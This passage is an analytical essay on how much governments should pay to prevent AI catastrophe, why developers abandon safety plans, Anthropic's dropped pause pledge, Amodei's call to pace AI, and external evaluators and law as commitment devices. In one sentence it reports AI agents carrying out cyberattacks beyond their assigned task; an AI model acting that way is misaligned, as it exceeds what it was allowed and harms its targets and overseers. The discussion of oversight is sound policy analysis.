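A government may not need to settle how much future people count before it spends more on preventing catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley (2023) argue in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more. Another argument for this spending comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is an especially important moral aim. They say this argument "overshoots" because it also implies that the present generation should accept extreme costs to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe.

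Without pure time preference, how extreme a value we place on reducing extinction risk depends on the size of the future. With a constant population and an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the future is worth 1,000 years of present wellbeing. Lowering extinction risk by one in a million is therefore worth less than nine hours of present wellbeing, which is not extreme. But if 100,000 people will live for each person alive now, as Greaves and MacAskill estimate, the same reduction is worth as much as a tenth of all the lives now being lived.

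The cost-benefit argument works with much smaller numbers. Suppose a catastrophe ten years from now might kill everyone in the United States, and a programme would lower the chance of that by a tenth of a percentage point. American agencies spend $10 million to prevent a death, so the programme is worth $10,000 per person, or about $3.4 trillion for 340 million people. Discounting at 3 per cent a year reduces the figure to about $7,400 per person. At 7 per cent, the higher of the two standard American rates, it is still about $5,100.

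The discount rate matters little here because the deaths would happen soon and the calculation counts only the people who would die. If the catastrophe were a century away, the same reduction in risk would be worth $520 per person at a 3 per cent discount rate and $12 at 7 per cent. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI than for slower threats, provided the danger from AI is near.

The weakest number in this calculation is the assumed risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point because, as with Jones's estimates of safety spending, nobody has measured how much risk a given programme removes. If the true figure were a hundredth as large, the programme would be worth $100 per person before discounting. The $10 million figure is also based on small everyday risks, and people may think differently about a risk that threatens everyone at once.

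Other critics object that a test based on living people's own safety leaves out the permanent end of humanity, which is a far greater loss than eight billion deaths on many moral views. Shulman and Thornley respond by adding what citizens are willing to pay for altruistic reasons. A programme that cost $12,000 per person would fail the undiscounted test above, but it would pass if citizens would each pay another $2,000 for the sake of later generations. Future people then count for as much as present voters choose, which was Marglin's view of democratic government.

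Critics also doubt that cost-benefit analysis persuades anyone outside the civil service, since voters and politicians often find it dull or even repellent. That objection is about how to campaign for a policy, and a government could adopt a policy because of speeches about humanity's future and still use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on it.

### Four reasons to abandon a plan

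Developers have announced plans for handling dangerous systems and later changed them. Discounting can cause such changes, but so can new information or competition, and some plans were never credible.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this last problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it says it won't build dams there. People expect that the government will prefer to protect them once their houses are standing, so they build anyway, and the government pays for the dams. Its values haven't changed, but the announcement stopped being useful once people had decided where to live.

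A promise to pause AI development can fail because rivals have no reason to believe it. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its safeguards aren't ready, hoping that its rivals will do the same. If they all pause, the result is worth 10 to the developer. If the rivals carry on, pausing alone is worth 2 to the developer and carrying on is worth 4. Rivals can work out that the developer won't pause alone, so its promise gives them no reason to pause. This could happen even if all the gains came on the same day, in which case no discount rate would change the outcome.

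The explanations predict different things. An impatient developer will drop its plan as the date approaches, even if it has learned nothing and its rivals have done nothing new. A developer responding to new information should be able to name what it has learned. A developer responding to competition should still be willing to wait when it has no close competitors. If the plan was never credible, well-informed people should have doubted it from the start. Only the change caused by impatience is an inconsistency that comes from discounting.

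### Anthropic's pause pledge

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its safety levels implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge.

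Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic will wait until it can match them. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances (Anthropic, 2026). In Version 3.4, it says that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases.

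Anthropic's main stated reason is competition. It says that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

Part of the explanation was new information. Anthropic had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Longer studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they moved slowly.

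Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gives a somewhat different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He says the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery, and that he mainly wanted to correct flaws in the policy's design. He never considered a voluntary pause a core goal of such policies, and he doesn't believe they would lead any leading developer to slow down significantly on its own.

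Anthropic's pledge to pause may never have been fully credible. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say they already thought a pause unlikely and point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended it to cases where a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

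Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression. One reader replied to his post on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some observers now consider developers' safety commitments worthless. The LessWrong copy of that post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, who claims he was right to call the policy empty. A commenter there asks where he said so in advance. The question is fair because doubts that people voice only after a promise fails are poor evidence that it was never credible.

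Competition seems to explain why Anthropic gave up its pledge better than impatience does. An impatient developer would want to launch early whether or not it had rivals, but Anthropic still promises to wait if it has a clear lead. That promise is untested, however, and no company is likely to give impatience as its reason. The timing also fits impatience. Karnofsky says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he thought that meeting the associated security standards in time would require pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting it just as severely. Anthropic therefore gave up the pledge as the prospect of a pause or severe restrictions drew nearer, as a hyperbolic discounter would.

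### "An extra year or two"

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all AI developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026). He also wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives the co-founder's two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors, and in a recent incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, agents carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. He warned that more powerful agents might cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models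 reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

Amodei doesn't say by how much, but we can calculate what would be enough. About 124 million people die in two years, or 1.6 per cent of everyone alive. Even if AI could have prevented all those deaths, a two-year delay would save more of the people now alive than would die because of it, provided it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1.6 percentage points. AI could prevent far fewer deaths than that at first, so a smaller reduction would be enough. Counting future generations would lower the threshold further.

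The change is towards patience, and the stated reasons for it are new information. Amodei's proposal still depends on his competitors. He wants developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. He then wants their governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need for pacing and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". It also reports that large AI companies continue to invest heavily in more capable systems. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook". Some readers dismissed Amodei's essay as marketing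 before Anthropic's planned share offering.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Jones's single-gamble models treat it roughly this way, while Bostrom's model lets safety work lower the risk. Amodei's point favours the second kind of model, but it doesn't show how quickly the risk falls. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei asserts, without argument, that good choices can make the risks very small. If good choices can't do that, an extra year or two might achieve little.

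### Ways to make a delay binding

Strotz's consumer could join a savings club, but an AI developer needs something to restrain a whole company, and perhaps its rivals too. It can set the conditions for a pause in advance, as the first responsible scaling policies did. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain kinds of misuse without pressure from its policy. He thinks much of this pressure came from the embarrassment of missing a public goal, which doesn't require an unbreakable promise.

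Fixed conditions can also distort judgment. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to stop development if it declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing model theft may have led it to neglect more ordinary security work.

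Whether a rigid pledge is worth these drawbacks depends on how often its conditions would require a pause that does more harm than good. Suppose that in 70 per cent of the situations that trigger the pledge, pausing is worth 10 units more than carrying on. In the other 30 per cent, pausing gives the lead to a careless rival and is worth 20 less. A developer that can't break its pledge gains 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. A flexible developer that never pauses when it should carry on does better if it pauses in more than a seventh of the cases where it should. If the pledge is wrong only 10 per cent of the time, the rigid developer gains 7, and the flexible one has to pause in more than seven-ninths of those cases to do better. Karnofsky has come to think that good conditions are harder to write than he expected, which favours flexibility. Someone who agrees with him about that, but has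 less trust in developers to pause when they should, could still prefer a rigid pledge.

Anthropic's policy has been easy to change. It went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust.

Outside evaluators can help show whether a developer changed its plans because of new evidence or out of impatience. Without them, people outside the company can't easily tell whether a developer ended a pause because its safeguards improved or because it grew tired of waiting. Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they publish their comments. According to Anthropic's log, the Trust has also been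 able to request a review since April 2026. Williams and Freund object that, outside these cases, Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

Amodei's proposal goes further by placing outside evaluators permanently inside each company, with access like that of employees. They would report incidents and check whether the company follows its own safety practices. They could reveal that a developer had ended a pause before its safeguards were ready, but they couldn't make it continue the pause unless someone gave them that power. They would also do little about competition, because a developer that honestly reports a high risk may still decide to go ahead.

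Binding law can deal with competition by placing the same limits on every developer under its authority. METR expected from the start that voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Anthropic says its recommendations for the industry would probably be best carried out by having third parties oversee all leading developers, possibly through national regulation. But Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Tolkien's Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a whole day to say hello. If a legislature had written the capability thresholds of 2023 into law, it might now be struggling to amend them because nobody could tell when a model had crossed them. A law also would not bind a country permanently. President Trump restored the 2003 rules on discount rates with a single order, and a new majority could repeal a mandatory pause shortly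 before it was due to end.
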